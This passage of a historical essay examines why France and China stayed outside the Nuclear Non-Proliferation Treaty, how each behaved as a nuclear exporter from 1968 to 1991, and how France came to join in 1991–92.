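The commentary contains a fairly orderly argument, though much of it is in the language of the Cultural Revolution, Mao Zedong's campaign against supposed enemies within the party, which was then at its height. Soviet leaders appear as a "revisionist renegade clique", revisionism being the Chinese term for their alleged betrayal of Marxism.

The commentator began with the superpowers' motive, arguing that they needed each other because revolution was spreading and both were in trouble. He cited American leaders who had described the treaty as the "child" of cooperation with Moscow, and he took this as a confession.

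He then argued that the treaty was unequal. It let the United States and the Soviet Union keep making and stockpiling nuclear weapons and adding bases, without promising not to use the weapons against countries that had none. Those countries lost the right to develop nuclear weapons for self-defence and faced restrictions even on peaceful uses of nuclear energy. He quoted an old saying that magistrates may burn down houses while ordinary people may not light a lamp. The word "unequal" had particular force in China because it recalls the agreements that foreign powers imposed on the country in the nineteenth century.

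He was right that the treaty left the superpowers free to build more nuclear weapons and included no promise about their use. The charge about peaceful uses is weaker, since Article IV affirms every member's right to civil nuclear energy, subject to inspections.

After objecting to the treaty's inequality, he claimed that it also increased the nuclear threat, because the two powers would be freer to blackmail others if they preserved their monopoly. This argument holds only if more nuclear powers would make the superpowers more cautious, which is the reasoning in the 1964 statement. Perrin had argued the opposite in Paris.

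The commentator also attacked the guarantees that Washington, Moscow and London were offering to countries that joined, saying they would turn those countries into "protectorates". He accused the sponsors of plotting to stir up feeling against China and to complete its encirclement by extending a nuclear umbrella to India and other neighbours.

Finally, he mocked the rule that the treaty would take effect once its three sponsors and only forty other states had ratified it. In his view, the sponsors had set the number low because so many countries resisted the treaty. But the General Assembly had backed it by a wide margin the day before, which suggested otherwise.

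He ended by predicting that the monopoly, which others had broken long ago, would "certainly be broken again".

He left out that the treaty counted China as a nuclear-weapon state. By then China had also tested a hydrogen bomb, in June 1967. China claimed to speak for the countries without the bomb, so it would have been awkward to tell readers that the treaty gave China a privilege it denied to those countries.

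### Resolution 255 as Beijing saw it

The Security Council voted on the guarantees, as Resolution 255, six days after the commentary. While considering a veto, French officials had privately described the draft as openly anti-Chinese, and the Council's rules help to explain why. The guarantees depended on action by the Council, and the United States, the Soviet Union, Britain and France could each veto action against themselves. Beijing was the only nuclear-armed government that could not, because Taipei held the Chinese veto.

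Taipei's representative cast China's vote, one of the ten in favor of the resolution, and so helped to pass a guarantee that could realistically be used only against the government in Beijing.

Washington and Moscow had other reasons for the resolution, which non-nuclear states had been asking for, and its text does not name China. It also worked badly as a way to encircle China. India, the neighbour the commentator singled out, had fought a border war with China in 1962, but it abstained on the resolution. It never joined the treaty either, so the guarantee did not cover it. Pakistan, China's friend, abstained too. The commentator's fear was reasonable given what he could know in June 1968, but it did not come true.

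### Should other countries have the bomb?

In 1963 the Chinese government said that if the imperialist countries refused to ban nuclear weapons, world peace would be safer the more socialist countries had them. Chen Yi extended the idea beyond the socialist camp at a press conference in September 1965. When a correspondent of the London *Times* asked whether China would share its nuclear knowledge with developing countries, Chen replied that China was ready to help with reactors and other peaceful uses, but that requests for help in making bombs were "not realistic". He said that any country with a fair base in industry and science could make a bomb with or without China's help. He added that China hoped Asian and African countries would do so, and that it would be better if more countries had the bomb.

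Fan quotes this answer as evidence that China was extremely cautious about proliferation, but his quotation has an ellipsis where Chen said he hoped more countries would get the bomb. Later American critics make the opposite omission. The National Interest's *China and Non-Proliferation* describes China's declared policy in the 1960s as support for proliferation, which is true of what Chen declared but leaves out his refusal to help. Fan's claim that China defended other countries' right to the bomb without making it official policy to help them get one is better supported.

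China had diplomatic reasons to encourage the others. An internal Chinese talk of 1965, published by the Wilson Center, describes how delegates at an Afro-Asian meeting publicly regretted China's tests and advised China to stop, then congratulated the Chinese in private. The speaker concluded that these countries supported China because they too opposed imperialism. Beijing therefore had reason, or thought it had, to believe that other governments privately admired its tests, which may explain why a vote of 95 to 4 did not much trouble the commentator of 1968.

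By 1978 China had stopped encouraging other countries to acquire the bomb. On 29 May its foreign minister, Huang Hua, addressed a special session of the UN General Assembly on disarmament, and Peking Review (1978), the government's foreign-language weekly, printed his speech. He still called the NPT a ruse by the superpowers, and asked whether the danger of nuclear war came from small countries without the bomb or from the two powers whose weapons were ready to fire. But he did not repeat Chen's hope that more countries would acquire it. He supported nuclear-free zones, noted that China had accepted obligations towards the one in Latin America, and defended every country's right to civil nuclear energy.

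Huang did not retract what Chen had said, and he gave no reason for the change. One reason may have been India's 1974 nuclear test, which showed that nuclear weapons could spread to a hostile neighbour, but this is conjecture. By then China was also taking part in routine diplomacy. In June its delegation submitted amendments to the session's draft declaration. The amendments appear in the United Nations' *China* (1978), and the first blamed the superpowers for the growing danger of war.

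### Principle and security

Throughout these years Beijing argued that countries should be equal, that the strongest should disarm first, and that the only real answer was to abolish nuclear weapons altogether. These principles required little of China, which could call for abolition while continuing to build its own weapons. In 1978 Huang told the Assembly that the other nuclear countries should join in destroying their weapons only after major progress by the Soviet Union and the United States.

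Fan attributes China's policy from 1949 to 1978 to security concerns. The United States had fought China in Korea, and in November 1950 President Harry Truman told reporters that using the atomic bomb there was under active consideration. American forces protected Taiwan in the crises of 1954–55 and 1958. Mao concluded that China needed the bomb to keep others from bullying it. In the 1960s the Soviet Union became an enemy as well. Fan argues that China therefore rejected anything that might interfere with its weapons programme and did not mind being left out of agreements, including some that favoured it.

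This explains China's refusal of the test ban very well, since China still had to test. It explains the refusal of the NPT less well, because that treaty did not restrict China's warheads or tests, or France's. If security was the reason, the danger must have come from the treaty's sponsors and the guarantees that accompanied it. The United States and the Soviet Union, both hostile to China, were cooperating more closely than before and offering protection to China's neighbours. France objected to the same partnership, but it was an ally of the United States and had little cause to think the two might attack it together.

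Zhan (2022), in *China and the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons*, puts more weight on opposition to "hegemony", China's term for domination by the superpowers, and on solidarity with the Third World. Almost all of the public statements support this. Yet most Third World governments voted for the treaty, and many signed it, so solidarity alone cannot have required China to refuse. China's wish to lead them is a more likely motive, and would have been hard to reconcile with accepting a rank that the superpowers had written into their own treaty.

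These are inferences, because most of the Chinese documents from these years are statements for foreign readers, and the internal talk of 1965 concerns reactions to the tests. Perrin's memorandum lists what France would lose by refusing the treaty. If anyone in Beijing made a similar calculation, it has to be guessed from China's public positions and conduct.

In 1964 the Chinese government directed almost all its anger at the United States. The commentator of 1968 cast Moscow as Washington's chief accomplice. By 1978 relations with Washington had improved, and Huang reserved his harshest words for the Soviet Union, which he said had a million troops on China's border. Beijing's principles stayed the same while its main enemy changed, which suggests that security decided how it applied them. Huang denounced the treaty even though several of the original grievances had weakened or gone. Beijing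 had the UN seat and had repudiated Taipei's signatures, and the United States was no longer its main adversary.

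## How France and China behaved outside the treaty, 1968–1991

France and China gave overlapping reasons for refusing the treaty but behaved very differently outside it. France promised in 1968 to act as members did, and it mostly kept to the letter of that promise. China said only that helping others build the bomb was "not realistic", and by the early 1980s it was helping Pakistan build one.

### Three French sales

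In the mid-1970s France agreed to supply nuclear plants to Pakistan, South Africa and Iraq. The treaty would have allowed a member to make the same sales, because Article III required only that inspectors be able to check what the exporter had supplied.

France's sale of a reprocessing plant to Pakistan caused the most trouble. Such a plant extracts plutonium from used reactor fuel. *Franco-Pakistan Nuclear Deal (1976)*, a Pakistani study, dates the first contract with the French company SGN to March 1973, more than a year before India's nuclear test. The two governments signed an agreement on 17 March 1976 that provided for IAEA inspection of the plant. Cabanel later told the French Senate that the agreement met the exporters' common rules on inspection and resale but did not provide for protecting the plant against theft or sabotage. He also thought that Pakistan's stated purpose, a line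 of breeder reactors, was clearly incompatible with exclusively peaceful use. Breeders are civil machines, so he presumably meant that the purpose was not credible in a country with one small power reactor.

Membership would not have prevented such a deal. West Germany ratified the treaty on 2 May 1975 and the next month agreed to sell enrichment and reprocessing technology to Brazil, which had not joined.

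In 1976 a French-led group won the contract to build two power reactors at Koeberg, near Cape Town. The sale satisfied Article III because the IAEA would inspect the reactors, but it placed no limits on South Africa's secret programme. South Africa was also building a small enrichment plant that it kept closed to inspectors, and this plant later made the uranium for its bombs.

Iraq, unlike the other two buyers, had been a treaty member since 1969. France agreed in 1975 to sell Iraq a large research reactor, usually called Osirak. The reactor was designed to run on highly enriched uranium, which can also be used in a bomb. Israeli aircraft destroyed it in June 1981, before it had started up. After the Gulf War, inspectors found that Iraq, while a treaty member, had run a secret programme that depended on enriching uranium with equipment it was building itself.

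France therefore kept its pledge by the standard of other exporters. The Pakistani plant is the doubtful case, because Article I also forbids nuclear-weapon states to help others make the bomb. By 1976 American officials were openly discussing among themselves what Pakistan wanted the plutonium for, and French officials almost certainly wondered too.

### How France left the Pakistani contract

France took about two years to back out of its nuclear deal with Pakistan. In July 1977 the American secretary of state, Cyrus Vance, reported in a memorandum that the French wanted to disengage and were already delaying (National Security Archive, 2004). Pakistan pressed them to deliver. In September the United States cut off military and economic aid to Pakistan, and restored it in 1978 once French work had slowed drastically.

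By September 1978 France had cancelled the reprocessing plant project in Pakistan, but it would not say so in public. *Smith-Jacomet Meeting* (1978), a US Embassy Vienna cable about talks with the French adviser André Jacomet, attributes this to fear of controversy in France. According to DefenceTalk, a senior American official also urged a low profile, because publicity would "severely embarrass" President Valéry Giscard d'Estaing. In November French civil engineers were still working at the Chashma site and keeping Paris informed, according to the State Department's *Pakistan Reprocessing Plant* (1978). French officials wanted to keep talking to Pakistan at least until they knew whether its military rulers would execute the deposed prime minister, Zulfikar Ali Bhutto.

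France eventually agreed to compensate Pakistan for the cancellation with 650 million francs in credits for French goods, according to a British record that NonProArchive summarises in *Pages 238-240 from FCO 177-540* (2023). Pakistan meanwhile got its bomb by enriching uranium with centrifuges instead.

### The export rules of 1976

The French government began tightening control of its exports before it gave up the contract. In May 1975 the prime minister set up a small group under the foreign minister to examine proposed sales of large nuclear plants and sensitive equipment. On 2 September 1976 a Council on External Nuclear Policy took over the main decisions. The president chaired it, and its members were the prime minister and the ministers for foreign affairs, defence, finance, industry, research and foreign trade. Cabanel writes that the government created the council after the South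 African and Pakistani projects had drawn attention from other countries.

At its second meeting, on 11 October 1976, the council adopted a six-point declaration. France would go on helping other countries with civil nuclear power, and would keep control of its export policy within its international commitments. It would not encourage the spread of nuclear weapons, and would strengthen the safeguards on equipment, materials and technology. It would guarantee fuel for the power stations it sold and provide services such as reprocessing. It wanted all suppliers to stop commercial competition from spreading the bomb, and it offered to discuss these questions with exporters and buyer countries.

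The promise of fuel was the most practical part of the declaration. A country that can rely on France to supply and reprocess its fuel has less reason to ask for an enrichment or reprocessing plant of its own. U.S. President Gerald Ford proposed much the same exchange that month. But the declaration did not ban the sale of such plants or mention Pakistan.

The council then issued an official notice to exporters in April 1977, which set out procedures for sensitive goods and listed the products that needed special care. It met eighteen times, the last in May 1983. France wanted national rules like those in the notice, which it could change by itself. But its foreign minister, Louis de Guiringaud, also said that a policy against proliferation works only if everybody applies it. Cabanel admits that independence and common rules were hard to reconcile.

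### A supplier group built to include France

India's test of May 1974 used plutonium from a Canadian reactor running on American heavy water, a form of water that lets a reactor use natural uranium. The test showed that exporters needed better rules. A committee of exporters, known after its Swiss chairman, Claude Zangger, already existed to set them, but it was based on the treaty, so France was not a member. Two months before the test, an American government report, the National Security Council Under Secretaries' Committee's *Action Plan for Implementing NSDM 235* (1974), had identified France's absence as a weakness, because members might ignore the committee if they thought France would undercut them by selling the same goods without inspection.

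Henry Kissinger, then secretary of state, decided to form a new group outside the treaty. The National Security Archive's *Declassified Documents Show Henry Kissinger's Major Role in the 1974 Initiative* (2014) describes the negotiations. West Germany and Japan were unlikely to join without France. The French feared that buyers would see the group as a cartel and that the other members would isolate France. In April 1975, Kissinger promised that the group would act by consensus, keep its meetings confidential, and exempt contracts already signed from its decisions. This exemption protected the sale to Pakistan.

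The group met in London, with Britain, Canada and the Soviet Union also taking part. By the end of 1975 it had agreed guidelines under which sellers would require IAEA inspection of items on a common list and a promise from the buyer not to use them for nuclear explosives. Sellers would also show restraint in exporting enrichment and reprocessing technology. The treaty's export rule did not mention technology as such, so in this respect France was helping to run controls that went further than the treaty it had refused.

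### Why France rejected full-scope safeguards

Canada wanted the London group to sell only to countries that put all their nuclear facilities under inspection. French diplomats answered in September 1975 that this was "tantamount to imposing NPT obligations". They proposed inspecting whatever the exported plants produced, including plutonium from later use, and said this would have practically the same effect. Their proposal would not have covered plants that the buyer built on its own.

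Kissinger sided with neither government because he did not want to lose France after working so hard to bring it into the group. A British compromise failed in November, when France would agree only to consider the idea later. President Jimmy Carter's administration campaigned for the rule in 1977 and found wide support, but France and West Germany still refused. In *Nuclear Suppliers Meeting* (1977), a telegram to the embassy in Paris, the State Department regretted both the refusal and the French view that the group had achieved its aims and should stop meeting. The group stopped meeting in 1978 and did not resume until after the Gulf War. The London guidelines did not cover all the buyer's facilities, which was partly why American officials had hesitated to publish them. Cabanel mistakenly says that they did.

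According to Cabanel, France argued that a full-scope rule would restrict legal trade and push developing countries to trade with each other, or even with China, where nobody could enforce controls. It also argued that tight conditions on the whole fuel cycle would lead some countries to build their own reprocessing or enrichment plants, which inspectors could not reach. At the London economic summit of May 1977, Giscard said that economic need would lead countries to evade global bans, and that suppliers should look for techniques that made proliferation less likely. France preferred to judge each sale separately.

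Some of this happened. After France dropped the Chashma plant, a member of Giscard's staff told the US embassy in Paris that Pakistan was determined to finish it and was looking for another supplier. When Western governments withheld reactor fuel from South Africa to make it join the treaty, South Africa obtained Chinese uranium. Cabanel was writing in 1992, after the Chinese sales had become public, so the reference to China may partly reflect hindsight, but the general prediction was sound.

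Events gave less support to the claim that looser rules would keep buyers from building secret plants. South Africa ran an enrichment plant closed to inspectors while France was building reactors for it, and Pakistan started work on centrifuges while it still expected the French plant. Both governments wanted material that inspectors could not see, which no sale under safeguards could provide. The argument also suited a French industry that was looking for customers. In October 1975 the Canadian prime minister, Pierre Trudeau, complained to Kissinger about "crass business interests" that called proliferation insoluble and kept selling, though he did not mean France alone.

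An American law of 1978 made full-scope safeguards a condition of nuclear exports, so the United States could no longer supply fuel for India's Tarapur power station. France took over the supply in the early 1980s, with American agreement and inspections only at that station. As late as 1990 the French president promised Pakistan a reactor, although the two governments never put the promise into an agreement, according to NonProArchive's *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540* (2023). In 1991 France dropped its objection to requiring full-scope safeguards.

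### China's help to Pakistan

For some years China seems to have acted on Chen Yi's answer of 1965. *Integrating a Rising Power into Global Nonproliferation Regimes* (Medeiros, 2002) cites reports that China turned down requests for help with nuclear weapons from Egypt in the late 1960s and Libya in 1970. Pakistan was different because it and China shared an enemy in India and already cooperated closely on military matters.

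The public evidence that China was helping Pakistan's nuclear program built up slowly. In 1977 American officials noticed that China was beginning to offer fuel services and technical help for Pakistan's civilian power reactor. In December 1982 the American ambassador in Beijing cabled that Chinese officials had refused to give an "unequivocal answer" that they were not helping Pakistan make a nuclear explosive. In a June 1983 briefing paper, the State Department stated with confidence that China had helped Pakistan produce material for bombs, and said it had possibly helped design them.

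The National Security Archive, which published these papers, had obtained no intelligence reports on the subject by 2004, so outsiders could not see the evidence behind the officials' conclusion. The Wisconsin Project's *Bombs from Beijing* (1991), which drew on interviews with American officials, reported that China had given Pakistan the design of a tested weapon and some of the uranium for it. The report calls for some caution because the organisation was campaigning to suspend China's trade privileges, but corroboration came later, when American and British officials found Chinese-language material among the weapon design documents that Pakistan had passed to Libya.

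Beijing denied all of it. In January 1989 a foreign ministry spokesman called the cooperation with Pakistan entirely peaceful. That May the official news agency Xinhua wrote that China, though it had not signed the treaty, "abides by the principles of nuclear nonproliferation". Both statements appear in *China: Promises on Nonproliferation*, a collection based on a speech by the American congressman Benjamin Gilman. Xinhua's statement resembles the French pledge of 1968, but the American evidence on Pakistan contradicts it. Article I forbids giving another country a bomb design, and The National Interest judges that some of China's conduct in the 1980s would clearly have violated the treaty if China had been a member.

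### Sales without inspection

China also sold nuclear materials in the early 1980s without requiring inspections. A briefing paper for Secretary of State Alexander Haig's visit to Beijing in June 1981 set out American concern about Chinese sales of uranium and heavy water to Argentina and South Africa on these terms. The Wisconsin Project, which quotes American and German diplomatic papers, also reports sales to Brazil and India. Many of the shipments went through a West German broker, Alfred Hempel.

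The papers suggest that money mattered more to China than any plan to spread the bomb. Asked about the Argentine shipment in August 1981, a Chinese assistant foreign minister said Hempel had guaranteed a peaceful user in West Germany, but admitted that other countries had since told China the fuel was in Argentina. The sales continued, and French diplomats who made their own inquiries concluded that Beijing had "no real policy" and that each department was trying to earn foreign currency. France was in a weak position to complain because Air France had flown the heavy water to Buenos Aires via Paris after Hong Kong and Luxembourg had blocked it.

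India was the most surprising customer, because China was helping Pakistan at the time. According to the same report, Chinese heavy water reached India until 1987 and allowed it to start a reactor that no inspector could enter. A government with a settled strategy in South Asia would be unlikely to help both sides. If the account is right, Chinese officials either did not control their exporters or did not ask where the goods went. The report also describes a small bribe that Hempel paid to his Chinese partners.

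### The reactor in Algeria

On 11 April 1991 the *Washington Times* reported that China was helping Algeria develop nuclear weapons. The story concerned a reactor at Aïn Oussera, south of Algiers, that American satellites had photographed some months before. Algeria had not joined the treaty, and China had not asked for inspections.

On 30 April China acknowledged the sale. The Foreign Ministry said the two countries had signed a protocol in February 1983, before China joined the IAEA, so the question of safeguards "was never brought up" (James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies, *China Nuclear Chronology*, 2011). It also said the reactor was small and for civil use.

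Whether Algeria wanted a bomb is still uncertain. *1991 Controversy over Algerian Nuclear Reactor Led Washington to Seek Chinese Assistance* (Burr, 2007) shows that American analysts disagreed. Military intelligence pointed to an anti-aircraft battery near the reactor site and to cooling towers that looked too large for the reactor's declared power. State Department analysts were worried but not convinced that the project was military, and noted that Algeria had kept the battery there only for about as long as the Gulf War lasted. Nobody in the government had explained the cooling towers by late June. The State Department had documents about the sale from 1988, but had mislaid them and found them only in March 1991.

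China then pressed Algeria to accept inspections, which began in 1992. The affair embarrassed Beijing, but China had signed the contract when it was selling to almost anyone, and the evidence that it meant to help Algeria build weapons is much weaker than in Pakistan's case.

### What their absence held back

France and China did not delay the treaty's entry into force, which came in March 1970, twenty months after it opened for signature.

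There is also little sign that France and China slowed the growth of membership. The dated list attached to Cabanel's report gives 63 parties at the end of 1970, leaving out Taiwan, then 112 at the end of 1980 and 141 at the end of 1990. (He gives 114 for the 1980 conference; the list omits East Germany, which had ceased to exist.) France's example should have mattered most to countries it had ruled, yet at least ten of these had joined by the end of 1970, including Cameroon, Mali, Senegal and Tunisia. Algeria and Niger were still outside in 1990. The most important late ratifications of the 1970s came from West Germany, Italy and the Benelux countries, all on 2 May 1975, after they had settled how Euratom and IAEA inspectors would share the work.

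France's position did damage in the London group of nuclear suppliers, which decided by consensus. France opposed full-scope safeguards from 1975 to 1991, so the gap in the treaty's export rule stayed open. France's absence from the treaty only partly explains its opposition. Being outside the treaty gave French diplomats their best argument, that requiring these safeguards would indirectly impose obligations France had refused. But West Germany had accepted those obligations and also opposed the requirement. If France had joined in 1968 with the same industry to support, it might well have taken the same position.

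China, which was not in the London group, did a different kind of harm by supplying buyers whom stricter exporters were trying to restrain. A treaty member could not lawfully have made those sales. Membership might not have stopped them, because Beijing controlled its exporters loosely, but other governments could have cited a treaty obligation, and China could not have answered, as it did over Algeria, that nobody had raised the question of inspections.

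Disarmament hardly depended on either country. The United States and the Soviet Union held nearly all the warheads, and they negotiated without France or China both the 1987 treaty that eliminated their intermediate-range missiles and the START treaty of July 1991. In 1983 President François Mitterrand said that France would take part only after the superpowers had cut their arsenals to much nearer the size of the others, corrected the imbalance of conventional forces in Europe and stopped competing in defences against missiles, submarines and satellites. In the early 1980s Soviet negotiators asked for French missiles to count on the Western side, but they asked the same about British missiles, even though Britain was a founding member of the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

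Treaty membership made little difference to nuclear testing. In 1990 the United States carried out eight tests, France six, China two, and the Soviet Union and Britain one each, according to figures from a Stockholm research institute cited by the James Martin Center for Nonproliferation Studies. That December the UN General Assembly voted 140 to 2 to call for a complete test ban, with the United States and France voting against and China abstaining.

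### The other holdouts

India, Argentina, Brazil and South Africa also stayed outside the treaty through the 1980s, and there is little sign that any of them gave France's or China's absence as a reason. India, Argentina and Brazil argued, much as France and China had, that the treaty discriminated against countries without the bomb. India also worried about China's nuclear weapons. If China had joined, it would have kept those weapons, and the treaty would have confirmed its right to them while denying India the same right.

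When France discussed the sale of a reactor, Pakistan said it would accept full-scope safeguards only if India accepted similar limits, according to NonProArchive's summary in *Pages 238-240 from FCO 177-540*.

South Africa is the one case with a traceable link between uranium sales and a country's staying out of the treaty. In 1981 the State Department told West German officials that its main leverage for getting South Africa to join was the country's need for reactor fuel. The Wisconsin Project, citing diplomatic papers, reports that by August the department had learned that Hempel was arranging two large shipments of Chinese uranium, and complained that they weakened American influence. China's sales made it easier for South Africa to stay out, though it might have done so without them. Cabanel attributes its decision to join in 1991 to the settlement of conflicts in southern Africa and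 easing tension at home.

Argentina and Brazil jointly renounced nuclear weapons in November 1990, while France and China were still outside the treaty. Argentina joined in 1995 and Brazil in 1998, both after France and China, and India has never joined.

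## How France decided to join, 1990–1992

A French observer attended the fourth Review Conference, which opened in Geneva in August 1990. Observers neither vote nor take on obligations, so France's official position did not change. The government later described its attendance as part of its growing role in the international debate on non-proliferation.

France was also working on non-proliferation outside the treaty. In June 1990 European Community leaders in Dublin adopted a declaration on the subject that France had initiated. France then helped produce a text on it at the Houston summit of the Group of Seven (G7), the largest industrial democracies. When a deputy asked in 1991 about the plan to sign the treaty, the government replied that joining was the logical next step after this work (Assemblée nationale, *Traite de non-proliferation nucleaire*).

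After Spain joined in November 1987, France was the only one of the European Community's twelve members still outside the treaty, according to the dated list in Cabanel's Senate report. Yet it was drafting common statements against the spread of nuclear weapons with the other eleven governments.

### Germany and Iraq

On 12 September 1990, while the Geneva conference was still in session, the two German states signed a treaty with France, Britain, the United States and the Soviet Union that settled the terms of German unification. In the treaty, both German governments reaffirmed that they renounced nuclear weapons and declared that a united Germany would keep its obligations under the NPT. France had therefore signed a settlement that relied partly on the NPT to keep Germany from having nuclear weapons.

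This gave France a reason to want the NPT to survive the 1995 vote, but it is hard to tell how much this mattered. The government did not mention Germany when it gave Parliament its reasons for joining. The renunciation was also in the unification treaty, which has no expiry date, so Germany would have remained bound even if the NPT had lapsed.

French accounts mention the Gulf War more often. Thierry de Montbrial writes in *La politique étrangère de François Mitterrand* (2018) that Mitterrand decided in June 1991, after the war, to end France's refusal to join. The government also cited the war in its bill. Both give little explanation of why the war mattered, and people often assume that the discovery of Iraq's secret programme persuaded France to join.

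Mitterrand announced his decision on 3 June 1991, more than three weeks before the inspectors who had begun work in Iraq in mid-May found the uranium enrichment equipment. That autumn the UN General Assembly heard that half a dozen inspection teams had mapped a large programme that the IAEA's regular inspections had missed. When he made the announcement, Mitterrand knew that a treaty member widely suspected of wanting the bomb had invaded its neighbour, and that French troops had faced weapons France had sold to Iraq, but he did not yet know how badly the inspections had failed.

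Iraq could also have been used as an argument against joining. Cabanel pointed out that the treaty provided no penalties and that the IAEA could only raise the alarm. A member could secretly acquire the skills to build a bomb, then leave on three months' notice. He recommended joining anyway because the treaty was the only legal instrument available and its effectiveness depended on everyone belonging to it.

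### Now or in 1994

On 8 May 1991, less than four weeks before France announced that it would join, a British official, R. H. Smith, discussed French membership with a French official, M. Thiobaud. According to the summary in NonProArchive's *Pages 135-146 from FCO 177-95* (2023), the French government was still considering whether to join at once or put off the decision until 1994.

The record contains no explanation for the choice of 1994, but it was the last full year before members would vote on extending the treaty. If the vote was the reason, it limited how long France could wait, but it does not explain why France acted three years earlier.

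The European Community better explains the timing. France's isolation among the Twelve on non-proliferation was a concern, particularly because they were moving towards a common foreign and security policy. France wanted that policy, and non-proliferation was an obvious subject for it.

Joining could also weaken the case for leaving nuclear export controls to national governments. All twelve Community members would then follow the same export rules, so it would be harder to argue that the Community should have no say in them.

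A second summary of the conversation, NonProArchive's *Pages 135-136 from FCO 177-96* (2023), also records that the French had already decided in principle to accept full-scope safeguards. Cabanel later presented the new export rule as a result of joining the treaty, but the British record suggests that France made the two decisions separately, and made the export decision first.

Much less is known about the following weeks. These British records give the French side secondhand and do not show who settled the question between 8 May and 3 June or which argument prevailed.

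### Mitterrand's plan

On 29 May 1991 President George Bush presented an arms control plan for the Middle East in a speech at the US Air Force Academy. He wanted every state in the region to join the NPT and place all its nuclear installations under IAEA inspection. The states would also accept a verified ban on making or buying plutonium and enriched uranium, stop producing, acquiring and testing surface-to-surface missiles, and eventually eliminate those missiles. Arms suppliers would follow a code of conduct for conventional weapons.

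French officials thought the plan was too narrow, and some thought it favoured Israel, which would keep its unacknowledged nuclear weapons while its Arab neighbours accepted controls. The Los Angeles Times' *After 2 Decades, France to Sign Nuclear Weapons Pact* (1991) quotes one official calling it "insufficiently ambitious". Cabanel shared the concern about Israel and feared that the plan might encourage chemical weapons and secret nuclear programmes.

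Mitterrand answered on 3 June with a global arms control plan, which France's acting representative at the United Nations, Jean-Marc Rochereau de la Sablière (1991), sent to the Secretary-General in *Letter dated 3 June 1991 from the Charge d'affaires a.i.* The plan covered chemical, biological, nuclear and conventional weapons as well as missiles, and called for an international register of arms sales. It proposed that countries in conflict first begin resolving their disputes, then exchange information about their forces, and only then reduce them.

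France announced in one sentence that it already applied all the NPT's provisions and had "decided in principle to sign it". Mitterrand hoped that every other state would join too. He also repeated his 1983 conditions for taking part in nuclear disarmament.

Bush's speech probably did not cause the French decision, because Paris was already considering immediate accession at least three weeks earlier, but it may have affected the timing. Bush had just asked the states of the Middle East to join the NPT, and a rival French plan asking the whole world to join would have been unconvincing if France had stayed out. Claire Tréan made a similar point in *Le Monde*, quoted in the Los Angeles Times, writing that joining placed no new constraint on France but should make its statements on disarmament more credible.

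Officials in Paris called the two plans complementary. The State Department welcomed the French one and chose to treat it as support for Bush's.

Mitterrand also wanted the UN Security Council to oversee non-proliferation. Under his plan it would encourage states to sign arms control agreements, coordinate policies where necessary and keep watch over the whole world. This required its members, "first and foremost its permanent members", to set an example. France and China were then the only permanent members outside the NPT, so France could hardly press for the Council to take on this role without joining the treaty.

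The next month, at the G7 summit in London, Mitterrand opposed a proposal for a G7 working group on arms sales and non-proliferation. According to Cabanel, he said that the G7 was not meant to be the world's directorate and proposed leaving the matter to the UN. Cabanel attributes this to the worldwide reach and legal authority that the UN would give the controls. France also had more power at the UN, where its Security Council veto gave it an advantage over Germany and Japan that it lacked in the G7. This was probably part of the appeal, though Mitterrand did not say so.

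In 1968 the French foreign ministry had mainly complained that two superpowers were running the world. By 1991 the Security Council offered France a share in running it, and the Council had just shown in the Gulf War that it could act.

### The new export rule

France adopted full-scope safeguards in 1991, after resisting them since 1975. Cabanel dates this to the London summit in July in one passage and to September in another. France may have agreed at the summit and made the rule official later. The French government gives the date as 24 September.

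That day the foreign minister, Roland Dumas, told the UN General Assembly that France was taking steps to exercise "complete control" over its nuclear exports. This wording, from the UN record, probably translates *contrôle intégral*, the French term for full-scope safeguards. Dumas also said that there was no real confidence without control, as Iraq had shown only too well. By then the inspectors had uncovered much in Iraq that France could not have taken into account in its June announcement.

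Britain announced the same policy on the same day, according to Hansard (1991). In May, Smith had suggested that the two countries make the announcement together, and the French had liked the idea.

Under the rule, members of the NPT could still buy sensitive nuclear goods from France. So could members of the Treaty of Tlatelolco, which bans nuclear weapons in Latin America, and countries that had accepted full inspection by agreement with the IAEA. Cabanel lists India, Pakistan, Algeria, Cuba and Israel among the countries this excluded. France could approve exceptions case by case if an existing installation needed equipment or technology for safety reasons.

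The rule did not apply to contracts France had already signed. This mattered for India, which bought French fuel under renewable contracts. Pakistan had no contract for the reactor Mitterrand had promised. According to *Pages 256-257 from FCO 177-540*, French officials later told the British that they would not discuss the reactor further unless Pakistan joined the NPT and accepted full-scope safeguards. The export rule required only the safeguards.

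Other suppliers were moving the same way. At a meeting of suppliers in October, recorded in NonProArchive's *Pages 43 from FCO 177-96* (2023), delegates heard that Belgium and the Netherlands had also adopted the rule and that Italy intended to. Germany, which had joined France in opposing the rule in 1977, proposed adding it to the suppliers' common guidelines, and Australia supported the proposal. The suppliers agreed to the addition at Warsaw in April 1992.

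The American political scientist David Yost argues in *Nuclear Debates in France* (1994) that joining the treaty changed French diplomacy but not what he calls "action policy", while the export rule changed policy substantially. This seems right. France could have adopted the rule without joining the treaty, and the treaty did not require it. In practice, France conceded more by adopting the rule in September than by deciding to join the treaty in June.

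### The bill and the Senate report

Dumas had promised the General Assembly that France would deposit its accession before the end of 1991, but France missed that date by seven months. The government did not send its bill to the Senate until 28 January 1992, and the reason for the delay is unclear.

The bill opened with an explanation of the 1968 refusal. The government wrote that the treaty had come out of a committee in which France "did not sit", but left out that this was only because France had left its seat empty. It also attributed to developing countries the charge that the treaty was discriminatory, without mentioning that the French foreign ministry had made the same charge in its own name in April 1968.

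The government then gave its reasons for joining. Tension between East and West had eased, and the Gulf War had made the spread of nuclear weapons a more pressing concern. Most states, including developing countries, had shown at the Review Conference that they wanted a stronger non-proliferation regime. Joining would also continue France's work with its European partners and fit the common foreign policy they planned.

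In the bill, the government also assured Parliament that joining would bring no new constraints or inspections for France as a nuclear-weapon state, and no changes to its export laws. Joining would not legally affect nuclear testing, and France would continue to carry out the minimum number of tests it needed. The government mentioned the 1995 conference when it explained the treaty's articles, but did not list it among its reasons for joining.

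Cabanel reported for the Senate's foreign affairs and defence committee on 15 April. He judged accession "essentially political" and expected it to have a fairly limited effect in France, which already applied the treaty's principles. He also thought it useful, because each new member bound one more state to the treaty's rules and so made the whole system more credible. He called extending the treaty in 1995 an imperative.

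He was right that accession changed little in practice, except that other treaty members could now hold France to a common text. Before that, France had judged for itself whether a sale such as the Pakistani plant was consistent with Bérard's pledge.

The committee approved the bill. Its members were more worried about a decision that Mitterrand had taken the week before.

### The test moratorium

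On 8 April 1992 the new prime minister, Pierre Bérégovoy, told Parliament that Mitterrand had suspended French nuclear tests in the Pacific until at least the end of the year. Ten weeks earlier, Mitterrand's government had promised in its bill to continue testing.

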